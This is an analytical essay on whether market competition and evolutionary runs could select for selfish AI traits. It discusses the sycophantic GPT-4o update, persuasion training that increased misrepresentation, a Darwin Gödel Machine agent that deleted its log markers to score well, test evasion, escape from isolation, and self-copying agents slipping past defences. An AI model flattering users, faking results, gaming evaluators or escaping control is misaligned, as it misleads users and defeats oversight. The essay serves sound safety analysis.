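Market competition can lead AI systems to exploit one another and defend against exploitation, and can create pressure to conceal cheating, without any laboratory run. A run therefore adds to marginal risk mainly if it produces these effects sooner or makes them worse. Markets give firms reasons to avoid sabotage, since a firm whose product crashed rival products could face lawsuits and lose customers, but a laboratory run can reward it, as Core War rewards a program for crashing its rivals. If agents learned sabotage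 in such a run and continued it after release, much of the harm would belong in $U$, the expected harm that markets alone would never cause.

How likely an evolved system is to be used outside the run depends on what kind of system it is. A Core War program is useless outside its simulated computer, but a developer could copy a prompt from a simulated market into a commercial agent. Competitive runs can also reduce risk. Kumar and colleagues suggest using them to attack systems before release, so that engineers can fix the weaknesses the attacks expose.

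## What markets reward in AI products

A Core War program only has to outlast its rivals, but a commercial AI product needs customers. They may choose an assistant because it works well or because it flatters them, and they may not mind if it works well by harming someone else. Whether competition spreads selfish traits therefore depends a lot on what customers can see and who is harmed.

### Hendrycks's argument, step by step

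Hendrycks argues that competition will make natural selection a strong force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. He starts from Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. One is variation, which he expects because armies, companies and private users want different things from AI systems. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that engineers have some idea of what their changes will do, whereas mutations in nature are blind. Harmful traits may therefore arise by accident less often, but engineers can't foresee every side effect, and selection can spread the ones they miss.

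Hendrycks says heredity requires only that each version resemble earlier ones, and he gives web browsers as an example. Internet Explorer lost its users to browsers such as Google's Chrome, and Microsoft moved on to Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. Boudry and Friederich answer that such free borrowing between rivals weakens natural selection. A trait that nobody wants might then build up less easily over many versions, but a trait that sells can still spread because rivals copy it. Hendrycks mentions the companies that copied TikTok's addictive short videos, and their products did not have to descend from TikTok to include them.

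The remaining condition is that some systems spread more than others because of their traits. Hendrycks points out that a product can spread because it is useful or because it only appears useful. He expects competition to also reward delegation and weak restraints.

A company could delegate more to an AI system over time. Suppose it uses the system to write advertisements, and an employee checks each one. After a year without a correction, the company drops the checks to save money. Later it asks the system for whole campaigns and gives it access to a bank account to pay for them. Rivals that keep checking have higher costs and lose business.

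A company has good reason to keep the checks if mistakes would cost it more than checking does, but it may misjudge this when mistakes are rare. If the chance of a serious mistake is 1% each month, the company has an 89% chance of getting through a year without one. If that mistake would cost $2 million, preventing it saves $20,000 a month on average, so checks that do this are worth paying $10,000 a month for. A company may still drop checks it needs because it hasn't yet had a serious mistake, even without pressure from rivals.

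Hendrycks compares an agent that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The less restrained agent can do everything the other can, and can also break the law when that helps it. But, as with the honest traders, this advantage shrinks if people can recognise the less restrained agent and refuse to deal with it. A bank, for instance, might give only the law-abiding agent access to its accounts.

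As historical evidence, Hendrycks describes how AI lost several safety properties as it improved. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Later systems learned for themselves and did much more, but their developers understood them less. This is decent evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that the systems became selfish. However, a selfish trait is easier to miss in a system that nobody understands.

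How worrying the conclusion is depends on what "selfish" means. Hendrycks often calls an AI system selfish when it automates a task and leaves someone jobless, which a steam drill could also do. Few people would deny that markets spread such technology. But his warning that humans could lose control depends on systems that deceive their owners, gather power or resist shutdown. Boudry and Friederich think he reaches this warning by switching definitions. He shows that AI development meets the minimal conditions for selection, then predicts the results of blind selection, in which nobody chooses what to favour.

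### When buyers reward safety

Boudry and Friederich argue that designers and customers choose with some foresight even when firms compete ruthlessly, so a dangerous product may sell badly. Their main example is aviation, which became much safer while airlines and manufacturers competed for market share. Passengers want to arrive safely, so a company that lowers its standards risks its reputation. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the expensive legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

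Nuclear power has become one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although some early critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors quickly would weaken safety standards. Some analysts now consider its safety rules excessive.

These examples differ in a way that matters for AI. Buyers avoid a harmful trait only as far as they notice the harm and suffer it themselves. Let $g$ be what a buyer gains from the trait, $h$ the total expected harm, $s$ the share of that harm that falls on the buyer, and $q$ the fraction of their own harm that buyers take into account when they choose. Buyers favour the trait if

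$$g > q\,s\,h$$

and the trait does more harm than good if $h > g$. So whenever $qsh < g < h$, buyers help to spread a trait that leaves people worse off overall. The table uses invented numbers, with a gain of 10 and a harm of 100.

| Trait | $s$ | $q$ | Harm that buyers count | Do buyers favour it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline skimps on maintenance | 0.9 | 0.8 | 72 | No |
| Coding agent fakes its test results | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | Yes |
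| Sales agent misleads a shop's customers | 0.05 | 0.9 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Same sales agent, with refunds and fines | 0.5 | 0.9 | 45 | No |

Air travel does well on both counts, since a crash harms the passengers themselves and is hard to hide. Nuclear power does well on neither, because an accident mainly harms people who live nearby and customers can't tell which reactor supplied their electricity. Reactor safety is therefore probably due more to regulation than to customer choice. Boudry and Friederich credit regulation in aviation too, and they claim that competition need not erode safety if customers, regulators or courts penalise danger.

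A coding agent that fakes test results may lose its advantage once customers learn to look for faked results, because $q$ then rises. Experience does less to stop the misleading sales agent, because the buyer is the shop, which may already know what the agent does, and the losses fall on the shop's customers. Refunds and fines work because they shift the cost back to the shop.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may be harder to regulate than reactors or aircraft. Reactor safety rules can address well-understood failures such as a loss of coolant, but a general-purpose AI system can fail in many ways nobody has listed. Engineers also can't fully explain how these systems work. Boudry and Friederich compare the engineers to early plant breeders, who knew nothing about the molecular basis of heredity and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes. But they don't think this lack of understanding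 alone would favour selfishness, because breeders who work by trial and error still choose what to keep.

Their reply is more convincing for some traits than for others. They doubt that markets would breed an instinct for survival and dominance, which few customers would want. But an assistant can flatter its users without such an instinct. If the flattery leaves users worse off, it is a selfish trait, and customers may select for it because they enjoy being flattered.

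### Training models to please an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested the effects of training language models to win over an audience. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronic goods on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

The language model GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 fictional people, each with a biography. The model being trained wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or article, and the audience members gave their thoughts and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou trained the model on the majority's favourite and discarded the other message. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts. Finally, they had GPT-4o check messages about new products, candidates and articles for harmful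 content.

El and Zou's headline figures for sales and elections pair a gain from one model or training method with a harm from another. The table shows each gain beside the harm from the same model, for models trained with text feedback. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won 55.9% of its contests with the untrained one. The percentages are the shares of each model's messages that GPT-4o flagged, before and after the model was trained.

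| Task and measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: gain in win rate | 0.5 points | 5.9 points |
| Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: gain in win rate | 3.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: gain in win rate | 7.5 points | 2.4 points |
| Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
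| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates of harmful content rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

Most kinds of harmful message remained rare. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's disinformation on social media, which rose 189%, or about three more posts with disinformation per hundred. Harm also did not always rise with success. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales, and Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation.

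The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misrepresentation in advertising still rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%. The findings on misrepresentation and populism are therefore firmer than the other two.

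It isn't clear how much of the increase came from the audience's preferences. El and Zou compared their trained models with untrained ones, but Shao and colleagues found that training a model on its own output can by itself reduce safety. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would help separate the two effects.

The experiment imitates a market but leaves out the refunds, lost customers and fines that can make cheating unprofitable. El and Zou point out that a false claim like the one about silicone could be illegal under American consumer law. They also suggest that real users might penalise fabrications because they know things the simulated audience does not.

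One result was also tested on people. Participants who compared product descriptions preferred those from the trained Llama model in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that the pitches became more persuasive to people, but it doesn't show whether customers would have stayed loyal after the product arrived.

No product or firm failed in the experiment. Selection acted on messages from a single model, which then learned from the winners. This is more like a firm training its assistant on users' reactions than like competition between firms. The firm or its suppliers can also intervene in such training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini for the election task through OpenAI's service, it rejected the job because of its subject. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

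### The flattering update of April 2025

In 2025, OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, a widely used model, partly on users' approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update, completed on 25 April, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. This update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It also said that each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

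An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone meaning to reward flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins 7.4 to 6.6. If approval counts for 40%, the flattering answer wins 7.2 to 6.8, and training makes flattering answers more common.

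OpenAI then tried the updated model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The test measured thumbs up or down, preferences between answers, and how much people used the model. These were much the same things the new reward measured, so the test had little chance of catching a flaw that users liked. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response.

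By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the model was not behaving as it wanted. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI first explained, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user can give an answer a thumbs-up today, make a bad decision because of it next month, and never go back to change the rating.

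Hendrycks warned in 2023 that training on human ratings could encourage models to tell users what they want to hear. The update is a fairly direct example of this, though other changes contributed too. Its withdrawal also illustrates the foresight that Boudry and Friederich describe, because OpenAI reacted to early usage and internal signals within days, without waiting for customers to leave. But the flattery was conspicuous, and a model only slightly more flattering than its predecessor might have passed the same tests and stayed in use.

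OpenAI afterwards promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block a release over concerns about behaviour even if users rated the model well. If it keeps that promise, users' approval will still influence its models but will no longer be enough to get a variant released.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested, partly because the change disrupted their work and partly because some of them missed the old model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Within three days, the protests led OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to announce that GPT-4o would return. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, Altman admitted that the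 company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways.

Users can show approval in a second with a thumbs-up, which can influence the next round of training. Attachment to a model builds over weeks or months of use, so a short product test would miss it, and a firm may not find out how strong it is until it tries to withdraw the model.

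Hendrycks expects that, of two AI systems, the one that is harder to switch off will stay in use. A system might be hard to switch off because its users rely on it for their wellbeing. The outcome was similar for GPT-4o, which stayed in ChatGPT for about six more months because its users protested.

It is harder to say whether the attachment was a selfish trait, because it may not have harmed users overall. The Reddit user described a benefit, but Platformer cites a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations posted online, which found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional or false claims to people who seemed to believe them. Those conversations were not a random sample, and they don't show how often attachment to GPT-4o in particular did harm.

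User attachment doesn't always keep a model in use. Days before GPT-5's release, about 200 people held a mock funeral in San Francisco for Anthropic's Claude 3 models after the company shut off access to them. The mourners lamented the loss of Claude 3's voice and performed a "resurrection ritual". OpenAI, by contrast, chose to restore GPT-4o.

On 13 February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The percentage may understate how many people would have liked to use GPT-4o, because OpenAI had brought it back only for paying customers and most people probably use the default model.

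Some of GPT-4o's style survived its removal from ChatGPT. After the first protest, according to VentureBeat, Altman planned to make GPT-5 warmer without making it as polarising as GPT-4o. OpenAI later said that users' feedback about GPT-4o had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which also let people adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. But GPT-4o's remaining users complained, Fortune reports, that GPT-5.2's added guardrails discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with the older model. OpenAI was responding to demand for warmth while trying to limit dependence, which is closer to deliberate breeding than to blind selection. This does not show whether users can become just as dependent on the newer models.

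### Models, products and firms

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but both the product and the company continued. OpenAI's notice to users explained that developers could still build GPT-4o into their own software. A model can therefore disappear from one product and remain in others, and its traits can continue in a successor after it is gone.

Economists have usually applied selection to firms. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian argued that firms survive if they make profits, whatever their owners intended. Even if firms picked their methods at random, the survivors would tend to be those whose methods happened to be profitable. By the same reasoning, a firm could profit from an AI assistant that flatters users even if nobody at the firm wanted it to.

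Profit is only a rough guide to quality. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008), Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson studied American factories that made nearly identical goods, such as concrete, which let them separate how efficiently a factory worked from the prices it charged. They found that strong demand, as well as efficiency, helped factories survive. If AI firms are similar, a firm with loyal customers may outlast a rival with better or safer models.

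An AI firm can replace an unpopular model long before the firm is in danger, so much of the selection among models happens inside firms. OpenAI's *Model release notes* give limited usage as a reason for retiring o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT in 2026. By then, only paying users could reach these models, through a settings menu, so OpenAI's own decisions were partly responsible for the low usage.

The Price equation can separate competition between firms from changes within them. Here each firm is a parent, $z$ is the share of its users who have a flattering assistant, and fitness is the growth of its user base. The covariance measures the effect of competition, and $\bar d$ measures the effect of changes within firms.

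Suppose two firms start with equal numbers of users, and the total stays the same. At firm A, 60% of users have a flattering assistant, compared with 20% at firm B, so the average is 40%. Firm A's market share then grows from 50% to 55%, which would raise the average to 42%. But firm A's staff decide that the flattery is harmful and cut it from 60% to 30%, while firm B changes nothing. The average falls to 25.5%:

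$$\Delta \bar z = 0.02 - 0.165 = -0.145$$

Competition between the firms increased flattery, but one firm's own decision reduced it by much more. If firm A had instead followed its users' ratings and raised the share to 90%, the average would have risen to 58.5%, again mostly because of the change inside the firm. OpenAI made both kinds of decision about GPT-4o within one week in April 2025.

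## Who controls reproduction

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day because it had never published the model's weights and could choose which version ChatGPT ran. No company can withdraw a model this way once thousands of people have their own copies. Boudry and Friederich argue that control over copying is a better guide to the traits AI systems will evolve than Lewontin's three conditions.

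### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* treats natural selection as a matter of degree. He places populations in a "Darwinian space", in which each dimension is a feature that a population can have more or less of. Populations that have a lot of the important features are "paradigmatic" cases of natural selection, and the others are "marginal". Most computer viruses are marginal because they reproduce without varying. Empires are also marginal because, although their traits make them grow or shrink, they don't clearly reproduce.

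One dimension is copying accuracy. Cells with a nucleus make at most about one lasting error per ten billion letters of DNA, which preserves useful traits but still lets new ones appear. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so most variation in AI has to come from deliberate changes. Another is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, meaning how often a small change to a variant makes only a small difference to its success. If nearly every edit breaks a program, selection can hardly improve it step by step. Godfrey-Smith also considers whether variants succeed through their own features or through luck, and whether they have specialised reproductive parts, such as eggs and sperm.

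Inheritance can be vertical, from parent to offspring, or horizontal, between members of the same generation, as when rival firms copy each other. Boudry and Friederich think the most important dimension is how far intelligent agents direct the process. People can design the variants, choose which ones to keep, or do both, and Boudry and Friederich think choosing matters more. A breeder who waits for random mutations will still get tame animals by keeping only the tame ones.

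The table uses this framework to compare an evolutionary run, a product market, and a population of AI agents that copy themselves without permission. Boudry and Friederich do not make this comparison, and the entries are rough judgements.

| | Evolutionary run | Product market | Autonomous copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of changes | Usually an edit or one new feature | Often a complete redesign | None in an exact copy, any size if the agent rewrites itself |
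| Inheritance | Mostly within a lineage | Within and across lineages, since firms imitate rivals | Mostly within a lineage, though agents could borrow code |
| Number of generations | About five in a short run, many more in a long one | Perhaps two to seven a year | No fixed limit while copies can find computers |
| Foresight | People write the evaluator and a language model designs the changes | Each firm plans its own products, but nobody plans the overall result | None from people, though the agents might plan |
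| Control of copying | The run's operators | Each firm, until it publishes a model's weights | Nobody, except where owners of computers find and delete copies |

A laboratory evolution run has more of the mechanics of Darwinian evolution than a market does, because its changes are smaller, its lineages are easier to tell apart, and it can go through many more generations. But a run has a single breeder, who can stop it and delete every variant, while no single breeder can stop a market. Autonomous copying by AI systems could combine the mechanics of a run with even less control than there is over a market, although a population of exact copies would have no variation for selection to act on.

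Evolution could still be directed if people lost control of it. Boudry and Friederich point out that AI agents with enough understanding of themselves could plan their own evolution. Lo and Zhao trace this idea to a 1991 essay by Farmer and Belin, who expected such evolution to be far faster than biological evolution because design would replace random variation. Such agents would choose successors by their own criteria, which might not include human welfare, so people could lose control even if blind selection is unlikely. Boudry and Friederich accept this but set it aside because it isn't a Darwinian threat.

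### The domestication argument

Boudry and Friederich describe today's AI systems as domesticated because people control their reproduction, which is the test biologists use most often. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. Some biologists reject the test. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, argue that domestic species arose from a wider range of relationships than human control, and that no earlier definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. If they are right, the word "domesticated" doesn't tell us who is in charge. Boudry and Friederich's argument can do without the word, however, because it depends on three claims:

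1. People decide which AI systems leave successors.
2. People want docile systems.
3. Selection produces the traits that people want.

If all three are true, AI systems should become more docile over the generations, even in a highly competitive market.

Boudry and Friederich support the first claim by pointing out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making altered copies of itself and competing in the wild. In an evolutionary run, people set the criteria for reproduction in advance by writing an evaluator, and a program then applies it to every variant. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see the Darwin Gödel Machine as edging closer to an ecosystem scenario, partly because it also improves the coding skills with which its agents write successors. Boudry replies that researchers chose its benchmarks and therefore still determine which agents reproduce. Researchers did set the criteria, but this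 gives them less control than checking each choice would. For example, researchers also wrote the evaluator that gave a perfect score to the agent that had deleted its log markers.

The first claim is less clear in a market, where different people select a model at different stages. Boudry quotes Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who object that a developer may select for docility, while platforms that use its model select for engagement or the ability to evade filters, and adversaries select for offensive capability. Boudry considers all of them breeders and adds that their different aims make AI systems less likely to converge on a single selfish type. In his view, an addictive AI product is like a cigarette, since its harm comes from a company's pursuit of profit and not from blind evolution. He may be right about who is to blame, but an assistant that spreads by making its users dependent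 has a selfish trait regardless of who selected for it.

The second claim is true of many customers and developers. Dog breeders killed aggressive animals or kept them from breeding, and AI companies retrain models that behave badly. But breeders also produced fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI systems to be as lethal as possible. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Buyers want safety mainly when they would suffer the harm themselves, and a docile assistant may help its owner cheat other people.

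Most of the debate is about the third claim. Charles Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders pursue a goal, from unconscious selection, in which they change a breed merely by favouring certain animals. An evolution run selects methodically for the trait the evaluator scores and unconsciously for whatever comes with it. Darwin also wrote that people can act only on "external and visible characters", and AI developers have much the same difficulty.

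### Failures that tests miss

Tests of behaviour can easily miss the rare catastrophic failures that Müller and colleagues warn about. Suppose, for example, that an agent does something disastrous in one task out of 100,000. It has a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 tests without a disaster. If users then give it a million tasks a day, it will cause about ten disasters a day.

To be 95% confident that an agent's failure rate is below one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 tests in a row without a failure. They would also have to repeat the tests for each new generation, because a changed agent may fail in new ways. A run that tests each variant a few hundred times can't tell an agent that fails once in 100,000 tests from a sound one. If the flawed agent also does slightly better on ordinary tasks, the run will tend to favour it. Testers can improve their chances of finding the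 flaw by looking for situations in which a failure is likely, but they have to think of those situations first.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that developers may be able to judge AI systems only by their surface features, but he answers that people bred dogs this way for thousands of years without knowing genetics. However, a breeder who misses a rare fault produces one dangerous dog, whereas a developer may run the same flawed agent in a million places. Dog breeders also lived with their animals for generations and had time to notice uncommon faults, while an evolutionary run can be over in an afternoon.

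Boudry and Friederich consider a related objection, that an intelligent agent might work out what its breeders want and hide its selfish aims. They think this may be circular, because an agent must already have selfish aims to hide them. Natural selection could explain the selfishness only if each generation became slightly more selfish without provoking the breeders to select against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

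Programs in the digital evolution system Avida evolved to evade a test of their copying speed, although none of them had any aims to hide. Harmful behaviour that is an advantage outside a test can therefore build up while staying hidden during the test, even if no selfish agent starts the process.

### Breeding for intelligence

Farmers can breed cows for tastier milk or maize for larger cobs without making either harder to control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of the *PNAS* paper from Szathmáry's institute, argues that AI is different because developers will breed AI systems for cognitive ability, which may help them deceive people and escape control.

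Breeders have a formula for such side effects. If selection changes trait $x$ by $R_x$ in one generation, it changes another trait $y$ by

$$R_y = r\,\frac{\sigma_y}{\sigma_x}\,R_x$$

where $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ measure how widely the inherited part of each trait varies, and $r$ is the correlation between those inherited parts. For milk and controllability, $r$ may be close to zero. Suppose that for an AI agent's ability and its controllability $r$ is −0.1, and that both traits vary equally. Ten generations that each raise ability by one standard deviation would then lower controllability by one standard deviation, even though nobody selected against it.

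The dispute is therefore largely about the sign and size of $r$. Boudry argues that $r$ need not be negative, because chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. This is good evidence about chess programs, but coding agents are a less reassuring case because writing software and operating computers are also the skills they would need to copy themselves. Boudry is right that ability alone doesn't give an agent a motive to escape. But an agent without that motive can still do damage if getting past a restriction helps it finish a task.

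*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* shows how strong a side effect can be. In each run, 20 agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic questions over 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten version of a successful agent's prompt. One market paid agents for every answer, right or wrong, and charged them for each token (a short piece of text) they wrote. Across ten runs, average token use fell from 309 to 160, and accuracy from 37% to 10%.

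The market charged agents nothing for wrong answers. Agents get more sums right when they write out their working, so selection for short answers lowered accuracy. Prompts evolved that told agents to stay silent and show no reasoning. When the researchers instead replaced agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, although with only ten runs this could have been chance. Rewriting the prompts therefore doesn't explain the collapse in accuracy.

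A second market fined agents for wrong answers, and accuracy rose to 94%. Breeders can therefore prevent a harmful side effect if they measure it and select against it. However, a small loss of controllability may be harder to measure than an arithmetic mistake. The experiment also relied on a well-known connection between long answers and accuracy, so it provides no evidence on whether intelligence and controllability are connected in the same way.

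### Imperfect limits on copying

Szathmáry's institute also warns that any imperfect limit on reproduction will select for variants that escape it. Suppose a million agents are spreading across the internet. Each tries to make ten copies and then stops running, and defenders block 99% of the copies. An ordinary agent leaves an average of 0.1 successors. One agent in the million has a change that gets half its copies past the defences, so it leaves five.

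After four generations, about 100 ordinary agents and 625 evasive ones remain. Evasive agents now make up most of the population, which will soon grow almost fivefold in every generation. The defenders may still think they have nearly won, because the total has fallen by more than 99.9%.

The institute concludes that human control of AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete". In this example, slightly less control would be enough. If defenders blocked more than 90% of even the most evasive variant's copies, every variant would leave fewer than one successor on average and the population would die out. But defenders also have to stop variants that don't exist yet, and every extra copy is another chance for one to appear.

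Boudry agrees that AI agents that reproduced in the wild would be hard to eradicate. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome, and he notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. But computer viruses may be a poor guide. By his and Friederich's account, most are marginal cases of natural selection because they do not vary, whereas AI agents might rewrite themselves in response to each defence. The comparison with parasites works better for now, because AI agents would depend on computers and electricity that people maintain.

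### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his essay on the brooms into a letter to *PNAS* titled *Domesticated, not feral*. According to Müller and colleagues, he agreed that the uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thought they had overstated how close it was. Their reply, published on 2 July, focuses on how to act under uncertainty and whether the threat is near.

Under the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. One argument based on this principle is that, since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

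Boudry objects that the principle tends to ignore what people lose when they reject a technology. He cites Denmark and other countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, although COVID itself caused far more clots. But he allows that a narrower "anti-catastrophe principle" might apply to extreme and irreversible risks.

The Rio text asks only for cost-effective measures, so it doesn't support preparing for the worst case regardless of the downsides. The downsides of a restriction therefore matter on either view. Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, and such a ban would probably sacrifice few benefits. A ban on all evolutionary runs would also sacrifice results like AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, so it would need stronger evidence of danger.

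To judge how near the threat is, Müller and colleagues cite reports of AI systems that copied themselves without being explicitly told to or by exploiting security flaws, though they accept that evolution did not produce these abilities. They also argue that an AI system that deceives people can gain leverage over them and perhaps use it to become able to reproduce with heritable changes.

Boudry replies that real deception requires a stake in the outcome. A moth whose wing pattern fools predators leaves more offspring, but whether a language model in use fools anyone does not affect its future copies. He quotes the researcher Eric Drexler's observation that selection in AI development acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that have to survive.

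Boudry's reply fits ordinary training better than it fits runs that breed agents. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, whole agents compete to leave successors, and one agent improved its chances by deleting its log markers. Its lineage therefore had the kind of stake that Boudry describes, even though the agent may have had no interest in its own survival.

A reader's comment under Boudry's essay cites the incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Isolation could also fail in evolutionary runs. But an escape alone would not start an ecosystem scenario, because the escaped agents would also have to reproduce with heritable differences.

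Boudry and the three researchers also disagree about a comparison with COVID. In their original paper, the researchers asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry answered that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, whereas AI systems have always been under human control. Müller and colleagues reply that he misunderstood them, and that they meant people already knew how animal viruses could reach humans and could have restricted those routes before the pandemic. Boudry doubts this, since many epidemiologists had expected influenza to be the greatest threat.

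His point about the virus's long history may be less reassuring for AI. He expects dangerous drives to take thousands or even millions of generations of blind selection to evolve, but an agent that designs its successors can make a change in one generation that random mutation might take thousands to produce. Design may not make a selfish trait evolve much faster, though, if nobody is aiming for that trait.

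### Testing for an evolutionary loop

In their response to the *PNAS* paper, Rana and Singh find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios useful but too vague for regulators, who need to know when a system has become able to evolve. They propose checking for five properties: replication, heritable persistence, variation, selection pressure and access to the environment.

The table applies Rana and Singh's properties to the Darwin Gödel Machine and to a typical commercial assistant that has a memory and a web browser and runs on its developer's computers. They assess neither system.

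| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine | Deployed assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Yes, the run creates a new agent in each iteration | Limited, the developer's servers start copies to meet demand |
| Heritable persistence | Yes, children start with their parent's code | Partial, memories persist for each user, and developers may reuse data and weights |
| Variation | Yes, agents rewrite their own code | Mostly from the developer's updates, with small changes in memory |
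| Selection pressure | Strong, from benchmark scores | Weaker and mixed, from ratings, sales and the developer's decisions |
| Access to the environment | Narrow, agents run commands in isolated environments | Broad, the assistant can read websites and may use customers' accounts |

The run has a complete evolutionary loop but little access to the outside world. The assistant has plenty of access, but its loop depends on the developer's staff, who have to approve the next version. A company could combine the two properties by giving the best agent from a run the assistant's access and leaving on its ability to rewrite and copy itself. Someone who had checked each original system only for the property it lacked would not have found either one especially dangerous.

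Rana and Singh describe Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its prompt, skills and memory while it works, and can combine these revisions with updates to the underlying model. This gives the agent more persistence and variation than an ordinary assistant has. Selection could act on the changes only if several versions of the agent competed.

Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but they don't say how much of each property is too much or how to combine the five. A regulator who only checked whether each property was present might treat a harmless run that evolves sorting programs as more worrying than a powerful assistant. The checklist is more useful for finding which missing property keeps a system from evolving on its own, so that its developers don't add it by accident.

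### Precautions for runs and products

In their *PNAS* abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose controlling replication, treating variants of a model as genetic material, and changing selection pressures to work against deception and loss of control. Rana and Singh turn some of this into specific rules. Their proposals affect runs and products differently.

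Central control of copying would change evolutionary runs much less than AI products. An ordinary run already has an operator who controls all of its copies, so a central authority would mainly decide who may do a run and what its agents may connect to. A company that keeps its models on its own computers could also comply. But central control is incompatible with publishing a model's weights, since anyone who downloads them can copy them without permission. Müller and colleagues' strictest proposal would therefore restrict the market for open models even if nobody did another evolutionary run.

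Lineage records would help with both runs and products. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep a history of their prompts, memories, tools, model merges and reward models. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive already serves this purpose, and a company could keep similar records for its own products. Records covering a whole market would be much less complete, because a rival that imitates a behaviour or trains on a model's answers may leave no record of where the trait came from.

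Rana and Singh also want every variant of an agent to be signed and revocable. A computer could then check the signature to confirm that an approved developer released a particular version, and stop running that version once it is revoked. This could help a company withdraw a harmful product quickly. It would add little protection in an isolated run, where the operators can delete the variant themselves, and it would not stop people from running an unsigned copy on their own computers.

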